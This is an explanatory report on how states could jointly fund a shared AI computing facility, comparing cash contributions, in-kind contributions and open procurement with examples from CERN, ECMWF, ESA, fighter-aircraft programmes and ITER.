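# Funding a shared multinational AI computing facility: cash, in-kind contributions and open procurement

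## What a shared AI facility costs and what its members can give

A shared multinational AI computing facility is a large data centre, or a small group of them, that several states pay for and use together. Its supporters usually want to train AI models that no member could afford to train alone. Before building starts, the members have to agree on what each will give, and they seldom have the same things to offer. One state may have money, another a site with a strong grid connection, and a third a working supercomputer, while a fourth may want orders for its firms that make cooling equipment. The contributions they accept from each other affect the price of the facility, how well its parts work together and who controls it afterwards.

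### The forms a contribution can take

The simplest form is a *cash contribution*, which a member pays into a budget that the facility's management spends. For example, a state might transfer $500 million a year and let the managers decide what to buy. An *in-kind contribution* consists of goods, services, staff, buildings, power or computing time, which the members credit at an agreed value. For example, a state might build the facility's electrical substation and receive credit for $300 million. The *host* is the state or organisation on whose territory the facility stands, and most of what it can offer is in kind.

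The facility must use the cash it receives to buy equipment. Under *open procurement*, it runs a competition that any eligible supplier may enter and picks the winner on published criteria. For example, it might request bids for 50,000 AI accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, that perform AI calculations) and take the best offer wherever the bidder is based. A *guaranteed industrial return* limits that choice, because if a member pays 20% of the budget, its firms must receive roughly 20% of the contracts.

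A government can also help without paying for construction. In an *advance purchase of computing time*, it promises to buy time on a machine that others finance and build, for example a tenth of the capacity for five years. The builder can borrow against that promise.

In return, members mostly get *access time*, the share of a machine's computing time that a contributor may use or give to its users. With 5% of the access time on a machine of 100,000 accelerators, a member could run 5,000 of them all year, or the whole machine for about 18 days. Accelerators differ a great deal in speed, so planners often count in *H100-equivalents*. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), defines one as the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. An accelerator with 2.5 times that peak counts as 2.5. (This is a rating of the chip alone, and tells a buyer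 nothing about how well thousands of them work together.)

### Where the money goes

Epoch AI also models the cost of a typical American site with one gigawatt (GW) of power for its computing equipment, about as much power as a million American homes use. According to the May 2026 results in *The finances of AI*, building and equipping such a site costs $38 billion (capital expenditure), and running it costs $0.9 billion a year (operating expenditure).

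Those two numbers are hard to compare, because a building outlasts a chip. Epoch AI therefore turns each purchase into a yearly charge, multiplying its price by a capital recovery factor. The standard formula is

CRF = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the life of the item in years. The factor comes to 0.24 for servers and network equipment and 0.13 for buildings, so a dollar of servers costs nearly twice as much per year as a dollar of building. On this reckoning the site costs $8.5 billion a year, and servers account for 60% of that. Electricity is small by comparison. At Epoch AI's inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% utilisation, 14% extra for cooling and other overheads) the bill comes to about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total.

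The least certain input is how long the chips last. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years, and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. That difference is ten times the electricity bill. The short life of the chips also means that states founding a long-term facility are committing to buy its most expensive part again, probably before the end of the decade.

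Other estimates of the capital cost are somewhat higher. Epoch AI's own estimate in November 2025 was $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for computing hardware. For Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives a figure of $47 billion, including about $32 billion for server racks. The estimates for smaller items come from Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Rasgon's estimate for electricity is $1.3 billion a year, more than double Epoch AI's, mainly because it assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

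The table combines figures from Epoch AI and Rasgon. The last column is a judgement about a typical member, which has no accelerator industry of its own.

| Item | Size, for a 1 GW site | What a member can give |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and their servers | 60% of yearly cost | Cash, or access time on machines it already runs |
| Network | Switches about 3% of capital cost; cables and other parts extra | Cash as a rule, since the network has to suit the accelerators |
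| Storage | 1–1.5% of capital cost | Equipment or cash |
| Building and cooling | Much of the $14 billion that does not go on computing hardware; cooling alone about 4% of capital cost | The building from the host; cooling from any member with suitable firms |
| Power connection and backup | Transformers 5% and generators 6% of capital cost | Equipment, or a finished connection from the host |
| Electricity | $0.6–1.3 billion a year | Power from the host, or cash |
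| Staff | Negligible for running the site; thousands of people if the facility does its own research | Staff on loan, or cash for salaries |
| Replacement chips | Most of the server bill again, every three to seven years | Cash |

Suppose a host gave everything it plausibly could: land, building, cooling, power connection and free electricity. At Epoch AI's rates, the $14 billion of non-computing capital is worth about $1.8 billion a year and the electricity $0.6 billion, which together cover a little over a quarter of the yearly cost. Nearly all the rest is computing equipment, which most members would have to buy from someone else. In-kind contributions can therefore reduce the cash budget, but they can't replace it unless some member makes accelerators or already owns a lot of them.

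A good site may still be worth more to the project than its price suggests. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compares a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates and finds similar total costs, which gives little support to the idea that a favourable location makes computing cheap. But the comparison leaves out how long a large site waits for its grid connection, and a host that can connect one now would save the project time as well as supply power. Not every state can connect a large site now. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW of AI data centres at about a quarter of the power that Japan generates on average, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. At that rate, a single site that draws 1 GW around the clock would take about 3% of Britain's average output, which is a lot for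 one customer but conceivable.

### Two proposals

*CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes a joint AI institute modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that its member states fund together. It asks for €30–35 billion over three years to buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each with two accelerators, and house them on one to five campuses connected by fast links.

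The itemised estimate totals €31.5 billion. Chips would cost €13 billion, the connections between them €5 billion, and buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure €6.5 billion. Staff would cost €4.5 billion, far more than in a commercial data centre, because the institute would employ 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year. Energy would cost €1.5 billion and other operations €1 billion.

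Some of this arithmetic is imprecise. The stated energy assumptions (470 megawatts of equipment, 80% utilisation, 25% overhead, 7 cents per kilowatt-hour) give just under €0.9 billion over three years, well short of €1.5 billion. And €24.5 billion of capital for 470 megawatts is about €52 billion per gigawatt, above all the estimates given earlier. Either the plan prices the chips cautiously or the chips would draw more power than it allows. Neither problem changes the order of magnitude.

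In the think tank's follow-up, *Building CERN for AI* (2025), most of the initial money would come as firm commitments from the EU, national governments and private companies. Countries that host a computing site or the central research hub could give more, "for instance by financing their own infrastructure", which would in effect be an in-kind contribution. Data-centre companies might offer favourable long-term prices. Firms could also supply staff or data to particular research programmes in exchange for part of the intellectual property. The funding chapter has no formula for dividing the cost among the EU, the states and the companies, and no method for comparing the value of a host's building with another member's cash. It puts the average life of an AI chip at four years, so the first €30–35 billion pays for roughly one generation of hardware.

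The second proposal starts from machines that already exist or are on their way. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, November 2025) addresses "bridge powers", its term for countries with real AI talent and hardware but too little of either to keep up with the leaders alone. Its case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so sharing that cost saves every member money. Each country can bear its own cost of using the model, which grows with its number of users.

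The memo's inventory includes the German supercomputer JUPITER, with 24,000 GPUs, the French machine Alice Recoque, and five planned AI gigafactories, EU-backed data centres that were to have more than 100,000 accelerators each by 2027. It values the EU commitments alone at over €20 billion. Members would give both funding and "distributed in-kind contributions". According to a note in the memo, states could contribute money, computing infrastructure, data or talent "in calibrated amounts", and would receive matching access and licensing rights. The memo does not specify who would set these amounts or how to compare the value of researchers with that of servers. The founding members would also have to decide whether to license the resulting models, run them centrally or release them. Another note acknowledges that computing power in practice means American GPUs, so even a fully pooled facility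 would depend on a supplier outside the group.

The Blueprint's cost projections already look low. Its projections for the hardware in the world's leading cluster are $5.7 billion in 2026, $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. In the same month, Epoch AI expected a single Microsoft site, Fairwater, to cost more than $100 billion by the time it is completed in September 2027. That figure includes the buildings, but they explain only part of the gap. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment, and if Epoch AI's numbers are right, that caveat matters more than the inventory.

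### The American yardstick

Both proposals are modest next to what the largest American firms spend. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts five companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at up to $828 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. The first four will spend nearly three times what they did two years earlier, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* counts Oracle instead of SpaceX and reports spending of $230.4 billion in a single quarter, about $2.5 billion a day. At that rate, the five firms would spend the equivalent of the CERN for AI's three-year budget in roughly two weeks.

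The comparison is a little unfair, because these firms build many sites at once and much of the capacity serves paying customers. A shared training facility has to compete with only one large site, and a smaller machine might be enough for some purposes. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats a cluster of 100,000 GPUs as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, and estimates that it costs $3–5 billion and needs a grid supply of 130 to 180 megawatts. A handful of mid-sized states could afford to build one.

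Members would find it harder to keep up with the largest AI data centres than to match them once. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a facility sized to match the largest on the day its members sign, and opened two years later, will start with about a tenth of the capacity of the largest at that time. Long negotiations over who gives what would leave a facility of a given size even further behind.

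### Three things "pooling" can mean

Both proposals speak of pooling, and the word covers arrangements that call for quite different contributions.

In the simplest design, the members jointly buy one site. A single management team orders one kind of hardware for one building, so cash is the most suitable contribution, along with land and power from the host country. Every other member pays for a facility in another country.

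Members can instead build several sites and run them as one machine. More than one state can then host, which makes in-kind buildings and power easier to arrange, but a single training run has to run across all the sites. Juijn and colleagues accept up to five campuses, each with 40,000 superchips and large enough to train a big model by itself. They reject the politically tempting option of giving every participating country a share of the chips. Chips exchange data constantly and at high speed during training, and Juijn and colleagues think separating them widely would slow the work so much that the public money would be wasted.

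The loosest design leaves separate national machines where they are and lets their owners exchange access time, so nobody has to ship hardware or hand over control. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists three public schemes among its models for shared computing: EuroHPC, through which the EU and participating states jointly fund supercomputers; the American National AI Research Resource; and the newer International Computation and AI Network. The weakness of this design is that the machines can't be combined for one large job. Ten machines of 10,000 accelerators each can do as much work as one machine of 100,000 if every job fits on 10,000, but none of them can handle a training run that needs 50,000.

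The Blueprint falls between the last two designs. It proposes a "semi-distributed" structure with fewer core sites than members, in which some training would run across borders and other work would stay at individual centres. As evidence it cites a project by GENCI, the French national computing agency, and the University of Bristol on federated learning, in which each centre keeps its own data and contributes to shared training. That project supports the claim that countries can train a model together without giving up control of their data. It is much weaker evidence that scattered machines could train a frontier model at a competitive speed, and Abecassis and colleagues expect concentrated computing to keep some advantage in performance. The value of an existing national machine as a contribution depends on how large that advantage is.

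## Cash contributions, open tenders and guaranteed national contracts

When several states buy one machine for one site, most of them can only help by paying. They have to settle how much each pays and whether the managers may spend the money wherever they find the best offer. European governments have settled both questions before. CERN buys magnets, refrigerators and electronics with money from 25 member states. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that produces global forecasts, buys supercomputers with the support of 35 states. Both organisations have detailed rules for turning governments' payments into working equipment, although CERN's purchases have little in common with an AI data centre and ECMWF's computers are small compared with one.

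### The contribution key and the annual bill

A *contribution key* is the formula that fixes each member's share of the cost. CERN uses net national income, which is roughly what a country's residents earn in a year after an allowance for worn-out buildings and machines. If N₁ is the first member's income, averaged over several years and converted into Swiss francs, that member's share is

share = N₁ / (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ)

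where n is the number of members. The averaging makes bills steadier, but it also makes them slow to react. According to CERN's *Scale of contributions for 2011*, the bills for that year rested on incomes from 2007 to 2009, so a country that fell into recession in 2010 got no immediate relief.

The table gives some of the shares that CERN set for 2026. Its last column applies them to the €31.5 billion, three-year budget that Juijn and colleagues propose for a CERN for AI. (Such an institute would have a different list of members, so the column shows only the order of magnitude.)

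| Member | Share, 2026 | Contribution to CERN, 2026 | Same share of €31.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.44% | CHF 251.9 million | €6.4 billion |
| United Kingdom | 15.07% | CHF 185.7 million | €4.7 billion |
| France | 12.96% | CHF 159.7 million | €4.1 billion |
| Italy | 9.64% | CHF 118.8 million | €3.0 billion |
| Poland | 3.31% | CHF 40.8 million | €1.0 billion |
| Estonia | 0.17% | CHF 2.1 million | €53 million |

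CERN's members pay a total of CHF 1.23 billion a year, and the AI institute would need about eight times as much. The first three countries in the table would pay nearly half of it. Finance ministries would probably examine the formula much harder at that scale, because small changes in a country's share would involve large sums. Germany's share of CERN contributions was 21.13% for 2024, and the fall since then has cut its annual bill by CHF 6.4 million. On a budget eight times the size, the same change in share would shift more than CHF 60 million a year to other members.

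The main appeal of an income key is that members don't have to value anyone's building or servers. But it sets contributions by what a state can afford rather than how much computing time it will use, so a large economy with few AI researchers would pay for time it can't use.

CERN's Finance Committee checks the calculation each year, and the Council of member states approves it. The money then goes into a common budget. ECMWF's *Financial Regulations* (2026) contain two provisions that a shared AI facility would probably want to copy. The first sets one ceiling for new commitments that run beyond the year and another for the year's payments, so managers can sign a supercomputer contract for several years without holding all the money on the first day. The second applies when a year begins without an agreed budget. The Director-General may then spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's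 budget each month, and members must transfer their shares by the 15th, so the computers can keep running during a dispute over the new budget.

### From specification to acceptance

CERN's procedure for a large purchase begins with the engineer who needs the equipment. In the training slides *Supplies >200kCHF*, Bellini-Devictor tells these engineers to write a *functional specification* for anything that industry already knows how to make. This specification states what the product must do and leaves the design to the supplier. CERN supplies the drawings for equipment that industry can't yet design.

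CERN then surveys the market and asks firms about their experience, finances and production capacity. A committee of engineers and purchasing staff reviews the tender documents, and CERN invites the firms that qualify to bid. The lowest bid that meets every requirement usually wins. Large awards need the Finance Committee's approval, which can add up to 12 weeks. After delivery, the engineer tests the goods and accepts or rejects them.

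CERN's full tender procedure takes nine months on average, against three for a simpler price enquiry, according to its *Annual Procurement Report 2025*. *Proposed revisions of the Procurement Rules* (Unnervik, 2023) pointed out that CERN had not changed its CHF 750,000 threshold for Finance Committee approval of competitive awards since 1965. In June 2024 the Council raised that threshold to CHF 1.5 million and reserved the full tender procedure for purchases of CHF 400,000 or more. That let CERN use the price enquiry for 65 purchases in 2025.

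A multi-billion order for accelerators would never qualify for the quick route. Epoch AI has recorded the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre doubling every seven months. If that continues, capacity will grow by a factor of about 2.4 during an average CERN tender. A specification that names a chip may therefore be out of date before anyone signs the contract, which is a good reason to specify performance and let bidders choose the chip.

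Price alone is also a poor way to choose a computer. CERN (2024) distinguishes awards to the lowest compliant bid from awards for best value for money, which are based on both quality and price. CERN had rarely used the best-value method, and made its first such awards for construction in 2025.

### CERN's industrial return coefficient

CERN's tenders are only partly open. They mainly address firms in the member states and favour those from countries that have so far received too little in contracts. CERN identifies these countries with an *industrial return coefficient*, which is a member's percentage share of the value of CERN's supply contracts divided by its percentage share of the budget, both over the previous four calendar years.

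Suppose a member pays 20% of CERN's budget and CERN places CHF 200 million of contracts that count towards the coefficient. If the member's firms win CHF 30 million of these, they have 15% of the contracts and the coefficient is 15/20 = 0.75. They would have needed CHF 40 million to reach 1.0. CERN calls a member below 1.0 "poorly balanced".

Some members will nearly always have a coefficient below 1.0, however fairly CERN runs its tenders. The average coefficient, weighted by each country's share of the budget, is 1 (leaving aside associate members, for which CERN has separate ceilings). So if one country's firms win a larger share of the contracts than the country contributes to the budget, at least one other country's coefficient must be below 1.0.

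CERN's *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (2025) explain how a low coefficient helps a bidder. If a firm offering supplies from France, which is well balanced, makes the lowest bid at CHF 10 million, a firm offering supplies from Germany, which is poorly balanced for supplies, can still win with a bid of CHF 11.5 million. Because the second bid is within 20% of the lowest, CERN invites the second firm to match the CHF 10 million and awards it the contract if it agrees. If it refuses, the next-lowest bidder from a poorly balanced country may get the same chance. A bid that combines supplies from several countries benefits from the rule if at least 60% of its value comes from poorly balanced members.

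CERN pays the lowest price either way, so this industrial policy adds nothing to its bill. I suspect few suppliers see the policy as free, though, because a firm from a well-balanced country can spend months on a tender, offer the best price and still lose.

 

When CERN (2024) proposed changes to its rules, it acknowledged that its long procedures make it a less attractive customer, which reduces competition and the number of replies. CERN can also split a contract to spread the work. The chosen firms then need only lower their prices to a level CERN finds acceptable, so the total can exceed the lowest bid. Bellini-Devictor lists the drawbacks of splitting as more supervision, higher cost and possible incompatibility between the two deliveries. Incompatibility would be serious in a cluster whose accelerators have to work in step.

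The results for 2025 are mixed. CERN counts 11 well-balanced members, one more than in 2024. Only Norway and Israel had coefficients below 0.4, which met CERN's target of no more than three such members. But CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* still lists Germany and the United Kingdom, the two largest contributors, as poorly balanced for the year from March 2026. Based on this list and the 2026 contribution scale, countries with coefficients below 1.0 pay about 65% of the members' contributions. France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory, are well balanced.

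An AI facility could not simply adopt CERN's coefficient, because it excludes utilities, small orders and anything that originates outside the member states. Servers make up 60% of the yearly cost of a large AI site. If the members import them, the coefficient would exclude most of the spending and measure only how fairly the facility had shared out the cooling and construction work.

### How ECMWF buys supercomputers

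ECMWF has bought computers with pooled money almost since its foundation in 1975. According to the history *First Cray in Europe* (2026), ECMWF's first Cray, delivered in 1978, cost about $8 million, and sixteen countries split the cost based on their gross domestic product. Members' contributions still depend on the size of their economies, under a scale provided for in Article 13 of the ECMWF Convention. ECMWF now has 23 full members and 12 co-operating states, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

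After an international tender for its current machine, ECMWF signed a four-year contract worth over €80 million with the French company Atos. The criteria for judging bids were committed performance, technical quality, the installation plan, flexibility and risk, environmental impact, support and price, and did not include the bidder's nationality. The Council of member states approved the deal in December 2019. ECMWF expected the new machine to deliver about five times the sustained performance of the old one.

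When ECMWF announced the contract, the Italian government and the Emilia-Romagna region were developing a new data centre for it in Bologna. ECMWF bought the computer separately, through its international tender, so Italy could contribute the building as host without anyone having to accept an Italian computer with it.

ECMWF is now buying the successor, part of which is for training AI models. Stotles' *ECMWF/ITT/2025/380 Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility* lists a bid deadline of 18 February 2026 and a five-year service. According to the advance notice on lrvalstybe.lt's *Italija*, a supplier may put the training machines in a data centre other than the one in Bologna or deliver the capacity through a public cloud.

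ECMWF's preparations show how a buyer can keep a technical competition open. According to *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility (HPCF) Clarifications* (2025), ECMWF gave suppliers its own forecasting programs as benchmarks months before the tender. Suppliers could adapt the code to their hardware until two weeks before the tender opened, but ECMWF would share every accepted improvement with all the bidders. Bidders commit to a level of performance, which they can measure on a smaller machine because each copy of a benchmark runs separately. To pass acceptance, however, the finished system has to run all the copies at once, so a supplier can't win on a promising test result and then deliver a machine that slows down under a full load.

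ECMWF also expects nodes (the individual computers in a cluster) that do the same job to be identical, and it refused a request to mix types in one of its groups of AI nodes. A buyer with cash can insist on identical nodes, which would be much harder if each member contributed its own servers.

ECMWF's finances are unlike those of a frontier AI facility. Its €80 million is 2 or 3% of the price of a 100,000-GPU cluster. Spread over four years, it comes to less than a tenth of ECMWF's annual operating revenue, which was £189 million in its *Financial Statements of Account for 2024* and includes income from sources other than its members. Computers would be an AI facility's main expense.

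### Cash in exchange for promised contracts

Some organisations take cash from their members and promise contracts in return. The best-known example is the European Space Agency (ESA), with its rule of *geographical return*. ESA's Convention defines a return coefficient much like CERN's and makes 1 the ideal value for every member. ESA applies its coefficient more forcefully than CERN, because its managers plan programmes around the expected shares. Members pay for the science programme according to national income, but in the optional programmes each government chooses how much to contribute, often with particular firms in mind.

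The rule guaranteeing national contracts brings in money that contributions based on national income alone might not, because a government that wants a satellite industry can pay to develop one. The drawbacks are that a lead contractor may have to choose a subcontractor for its nationality, and that several countries may maintain factories for the same part. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended phasing out the rule for these reasons.

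ESA's own reform is more cautious. Its Director General, Josef Aschbacher, has promoted a principle of "fair contribution", under which firms compete first and governments then adjust their payments to the result. If a state expected to pay €100 million but its firms won only €80 million of work, it would pay about €80 million, and states whose firms won more than expected would pay more. ESA took a similar approach with its European Launcher Challenge in 2025, when it preselected five rocket companies before governments settled how much to pay. The main weakness is that a government may refuse to increase its payment when its firms win more work.

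The idea has a more basic problem for AI hardware. If an American company wins the largest contract, no member's payment rises to match it. Guaranteed returns have the same limit, since money spent on hardware from outside the membership can't return to members as contracts. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion, of which about $14 billion is for things other than computing hardware. A member that paid 20% of the total would contribute $7.6 billion, but 20% of the non-hardware spending is only $2.8 billion. Even that is optimistic, since much of the construction work would go to local firms in the host country.

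### Eurofighter, the F-35 and Hartley's rule

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain tied work to payments on a very large project, the Eurofighter fighter aircraft. They divided the work according to the number of aircraft each planned to buy. They originally planned to buy 765, which gave Britain and Germany about 33% of the work each, Italy 21% and Spain 13%. After orders fell to 620, Britain's share rose to about 37% and Germany's fell to about 30%. Each country has its own final assembly line. One line could have assembled all the aircraft, but each government wanted the jobs and skills at home.

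In the American-led F-35 programme, by contrast, eight partner countries helped pay for development, and their firms then competed for work from Lockheed Martin and its main suppliers, with no guaranteed share. However, Lockheed Martin did set aside some work for particular countries, and Italy has its own assembly line.

Keith Hartley, a British defence economist, has proposed a rule of thumb for the cost of such partnerships: the total cost of joint development rises with the square root of the number of partners. If one country could develop the aircraft alone for D, then n countries together will spend

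total = √n × D, or D/√n each if they share equally.

With four partners, the total is 2D, twice the cost of a national project, so each partner pays half of D. If cooperation added no cost, each would pay a quarter of D. Under this rule, each country's bill still falls as others join, but more slowly than if they simply divided the cost of a national project.

There is little evidence for the exact formula. Nobody has built the same aircraft both alone and with partners, so D is always an estimate. There are few projects to compare, and governments tend to seek partners for the most ambitious ones, which might have overrun anyway. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2011 that the cost of each British Eurofighter had risen by 75%, but that was measured against an early forecast, and part of the rise came from buying fewer aircraft. The estimated cost of the F-35 programme also rose,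 from $233 billion in 2001 to nearly $400 billion in 2012, for about 400 fewer aircraft, so competitive awards evidently don't keep a difficult project on budget. The number of partners may also matter less than how they divide the work. Hartley's rule implies that having nine countries tripled the F-35's development cost, which is hard to believe of a programme with one dominant customer and one lead contractor.

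An AI data centre also needs much less development than a fighter, because most of the budget goes on products that suppliers already sell. In the CERN for AI plan, staff account for €4.5 billion of the €31.5 billion budget. If all of that were development work and having four partners doubled its cost, the total would rise by 14%, to €36 billion. The total would double only if the rule applied to the whole budget. The risk of higher costs grows if members insist on designing their own chips or on dividing one cluster among several national suppliers.

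### Where cash can fail

A member that pays in cash can stop paying. CERN faced a mild version of this problem when it waived Ukraine's entire contribution for the year because of the war, and the member states covered the gap in proportion to their shares (CERN, 2026). The gap was easy to cover because it was only about CHF 1 million. If Germany stopped paying, the same method would raise every other member's bill by about 26%. ECMWF's rules allow it to charge interest on overdue contributions, which discourages late payment but would hardly stop a government that has decided to leave.

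Hoos and Irgens, two board members of a European association of AI laboratories, see CERN's treaty as the answer because it makes funding stable for decades. Their argument is convincing for routine payments but weaker for new investment, which members still have to agree on. In June 2026, four months after the deadline for bids, ECMWF's *Computing power is the backbone for sustaining world-leading weather forecasts* still urged its 35 states to invest in the next supercomputer. ECMWF (2026) reported that the Council had discussed the risks of having too little capacity. An AI facility has to replace its chips every few years, so its founders would be wise to commit money for the second generation when they sign for the first.

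Changes in exchange rates can also be expensive. ECMWF keeps its budget in pounds, but its Atos contract was priced in euros. It records currency gains and losses in a separate account that it clears each year. The CERN for AI plan sets aside €13 billion for chips from an American company. If the chips are priced in dollars and the euro falls 10% against the dollar before payment, they will cost about €1.4 billion more, nearly as much as the plan's energy budget for three years. The facility can fix the rate in advance through a bank or hold part of its budget in dollars. Both options cost money and require members to commit their funds early.

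Parliaments have to explain why taxpayers' money is building a data centre in another country, and guaranteed contracts are the traditional answer. CERN's figures suggest that a weaker promise can be enough, since Germany and Britain remain its largest contributors although their firms receive less than their share of contracts. The F-35 partners also accepted competition for contracts. In both cases, however, members get something else they value, which is physics research at CERN and aircraft in the F-35 programme. An AI facility would have to offer access time, and a parliament might reasonably ask for a firm entitlement to it before approving the money.

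The shortage of accelerator suppliers is the hardest problem to solve with better rules. Open procurement works by making sellers compete, and recent European orders show how few there are. For LUMI-AI, a €387.8 million supercomputer in Finland, the French company Bull will use chips from AMD, which The Standard's *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity* calls Nvidia's main competitor. In Bologna, the main part of the IT4LIA machine uses Dell servers with Nvidia chips, according to LineaEDP's *Dell Technologies realizza il supercomputer IT4LIA presso il DAMA Tecnopolo di Bologna*. A European firm, Axelera AI, supplies accelerators only for a separate section that runs trained models. Several companies can compete to assemble such a machine, but much of the price depends on what AMD or Nvidia, both American, charges them for chips.

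A buyer can at least keep both chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, competing for the order. ECMWF, for example, intends its forecasting software to run on as many kinds of hardware as possible, and its specification accepts both companies' communication libraries. Buying jointly also makes the order bigger, though the extra bargaining power is easy to overestimate. The CERN for AI plan's €13 billion chip budget, spread over three years, is less than 2% of what five American companies plan to invest in 2026 alone. Guaranteed national contracts would not help here, because they can only move work between existing firms.

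## Members that build and deliver parts of the facility

A government that would rather not pay for a data centre abroad can offer to build part of it instead, and give the orders to its own firms. The fullest test of this arrangement is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France. Its seven members (China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) signed the founding treaty in 2006 and supply most of the machine as finished parts.

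An AI data centre is much easier to build than a fusion reactor because manufacturers already make its chips and transformers, whereas many of ITER's parts had never been made before. But the members of an AI facility would face some of the same problems whenever one member's equipment had to fit another's.

### How the members divided the reactor

Europe, as the host of the ITER fusion reactor, provides five-elevenths of the construction (about 45%), and each of the other six members provides one-eleventh (about 9%). According to ITER, members deliver nine-tenths of these contributions as components, systems or buildings, and the rest as cash. Once the reactor runs, Europe will pay 34% of the costs, Japan and the United States 13% each, and the other four members 10% each.

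Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), each member contributes through a *domestic agency*, which has its own staff and budget and signs contracts with industry. Europe's agency is Fusion for Energy. The ITER Organization, the central body in France, is responsible for the overall design, assembles the parts and answers to the French nuclear regulator. It has no contract with the manufacturers of most parts.

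The members divided the work into about 140 *procurement arrangements*, each setting out the technical requirements for a component, a system or some construction work. Besides considering expertise, the provisional allocation tried to share out the difficult and easy work and to give each member a proportional role, according to Strawbridge's *Project Management in Large Collaborations*. Serrano Martínez (2016), an engineer at Fusion for Energy, writes in *The — probably — most challenging project management endeavour in the entire world* that the members split many components so that several of them could work on the technically exciting ones. For example, six of the seven members make parts of the magnets, and Russia, Japan and Europe share the exhaust system, according to Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, which summarises an article in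 *The Economist*.

ITER's vacuum vessel, a steel chamber, consists of nine sectors that weigh 440 tonnes each and have to fit together to within a few millimetres. South Korea originally agreed to make two of them and Europe the other seven (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). In 2016 the members reassigned two of Europe's sectors to Korea. The treaty permits such changes if the members concerned consent and the overall cost shares stay the same. Korea delivered its four sectors between 2020 and November 2024, and Europe's last one arrived in October 2026, 16 years after its manufacture began.

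### Credits in place of prices

Wages and prices differ so much among ITER's members that they couldn't measure their contributions by adding up what each had spent. They created a currency, the ITER Unit of Account (IUA), and gave each procurement arrangement a value in it. A member receives that value as credit when it successfully completes the part, regardless of what the part cost to make.

Suppose a part carries a credit of 50,000 IUA. *Money talks* (Dulon, 2011) gives the 2010 rate as €1,552 per unit, so the credit is worth about €78 million. If the member's factory makes the part for €60 million, the member meets its obligation for €18 million less than the credit is worth. If the factory needs €100 million, the member pays the extra €22 million and receives no more credit.

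This protects the other members from cost overruns at one member's factory. Exchange rates also matter less, because a member that pays its own firms in its own currency still owes the same part if that currency falls. Fusion for Energy's *What is the European contribution to ITER?* gives this as the advantage over cash. The credits are not completely fixed. Each year, ITER adjusts them for refinements to the members' arrangements and for design changes that require extra investment (ITER, 2025).

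The drawback is that nobody knows exactly what the reactor costs. By 2011 the members had capped construction at 4.7 million IUA, or €7.3 billion at the 2010 rate. Europe's five-elevenths of that would be €3.3 billion, but the EU estimated its contribution at €6.6 billion. The two figures may not cover exactly the same items. ITER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2017) estimated the cost of the whole project at about €13 billion if Europe manufactured everything, and said a more precise figure was impossible because production costs vary from member to member.

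The ITER Organization handles more money than one might expect from the nine-tenths figure, which describes how the members originally divided the construction work. According to ITER, it received €531 million in cash and €180 million in kind in 2021, and €541 million in cash and €82 million in kind in 2023. By the 2020s much of the activity had moved from the factories to the site, where the organisation has to pay staff and contractors. But it still does not control what the domestic agencies spend at home, where most of the hardware comes from.

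### How one member's problem reaches the others

Missing design information can delay construction before any manufacturing falls behind. Fusion for Energy had to hire a builder for ITER's tokamak building, but the ITER Organization couldn't specify the building until the other agencies had described the equipment it would hold. Rem Haange, ITER's technical director, said that when he arrived in 2011 those agencies had supplied no data. Scientific American's *Nuclear Fusion Project Struggles to Put the Pieces Together*, a reprint of an October 2012 *Nature* article, reports that ITER therefore didn't expect to finish the design until March 2013, although Fusion for Energy had to invite bids by the end of 2012 to stay on schedule.

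When a part is late, it also delays parts that other members have finished. ITER's assembly teams join each vessel sector to two magnet coils and a thermal shield before lowering the whole module into the reactor pit, so a finished sector has to wait if one coil is missing. In February 2017, ITER's director told American officials that the project was on schedule, with one large coil almost ready to ship and a vessel sector due by the end of the year. The manufacturers finished them in January and April 2020, according to *World's Largest Fusion Project Is in Big Trouble, New Documents Reveal*, an investigation by Charles Seife in Scientific American. The official start of assembly slipped from 2018 to 2020.

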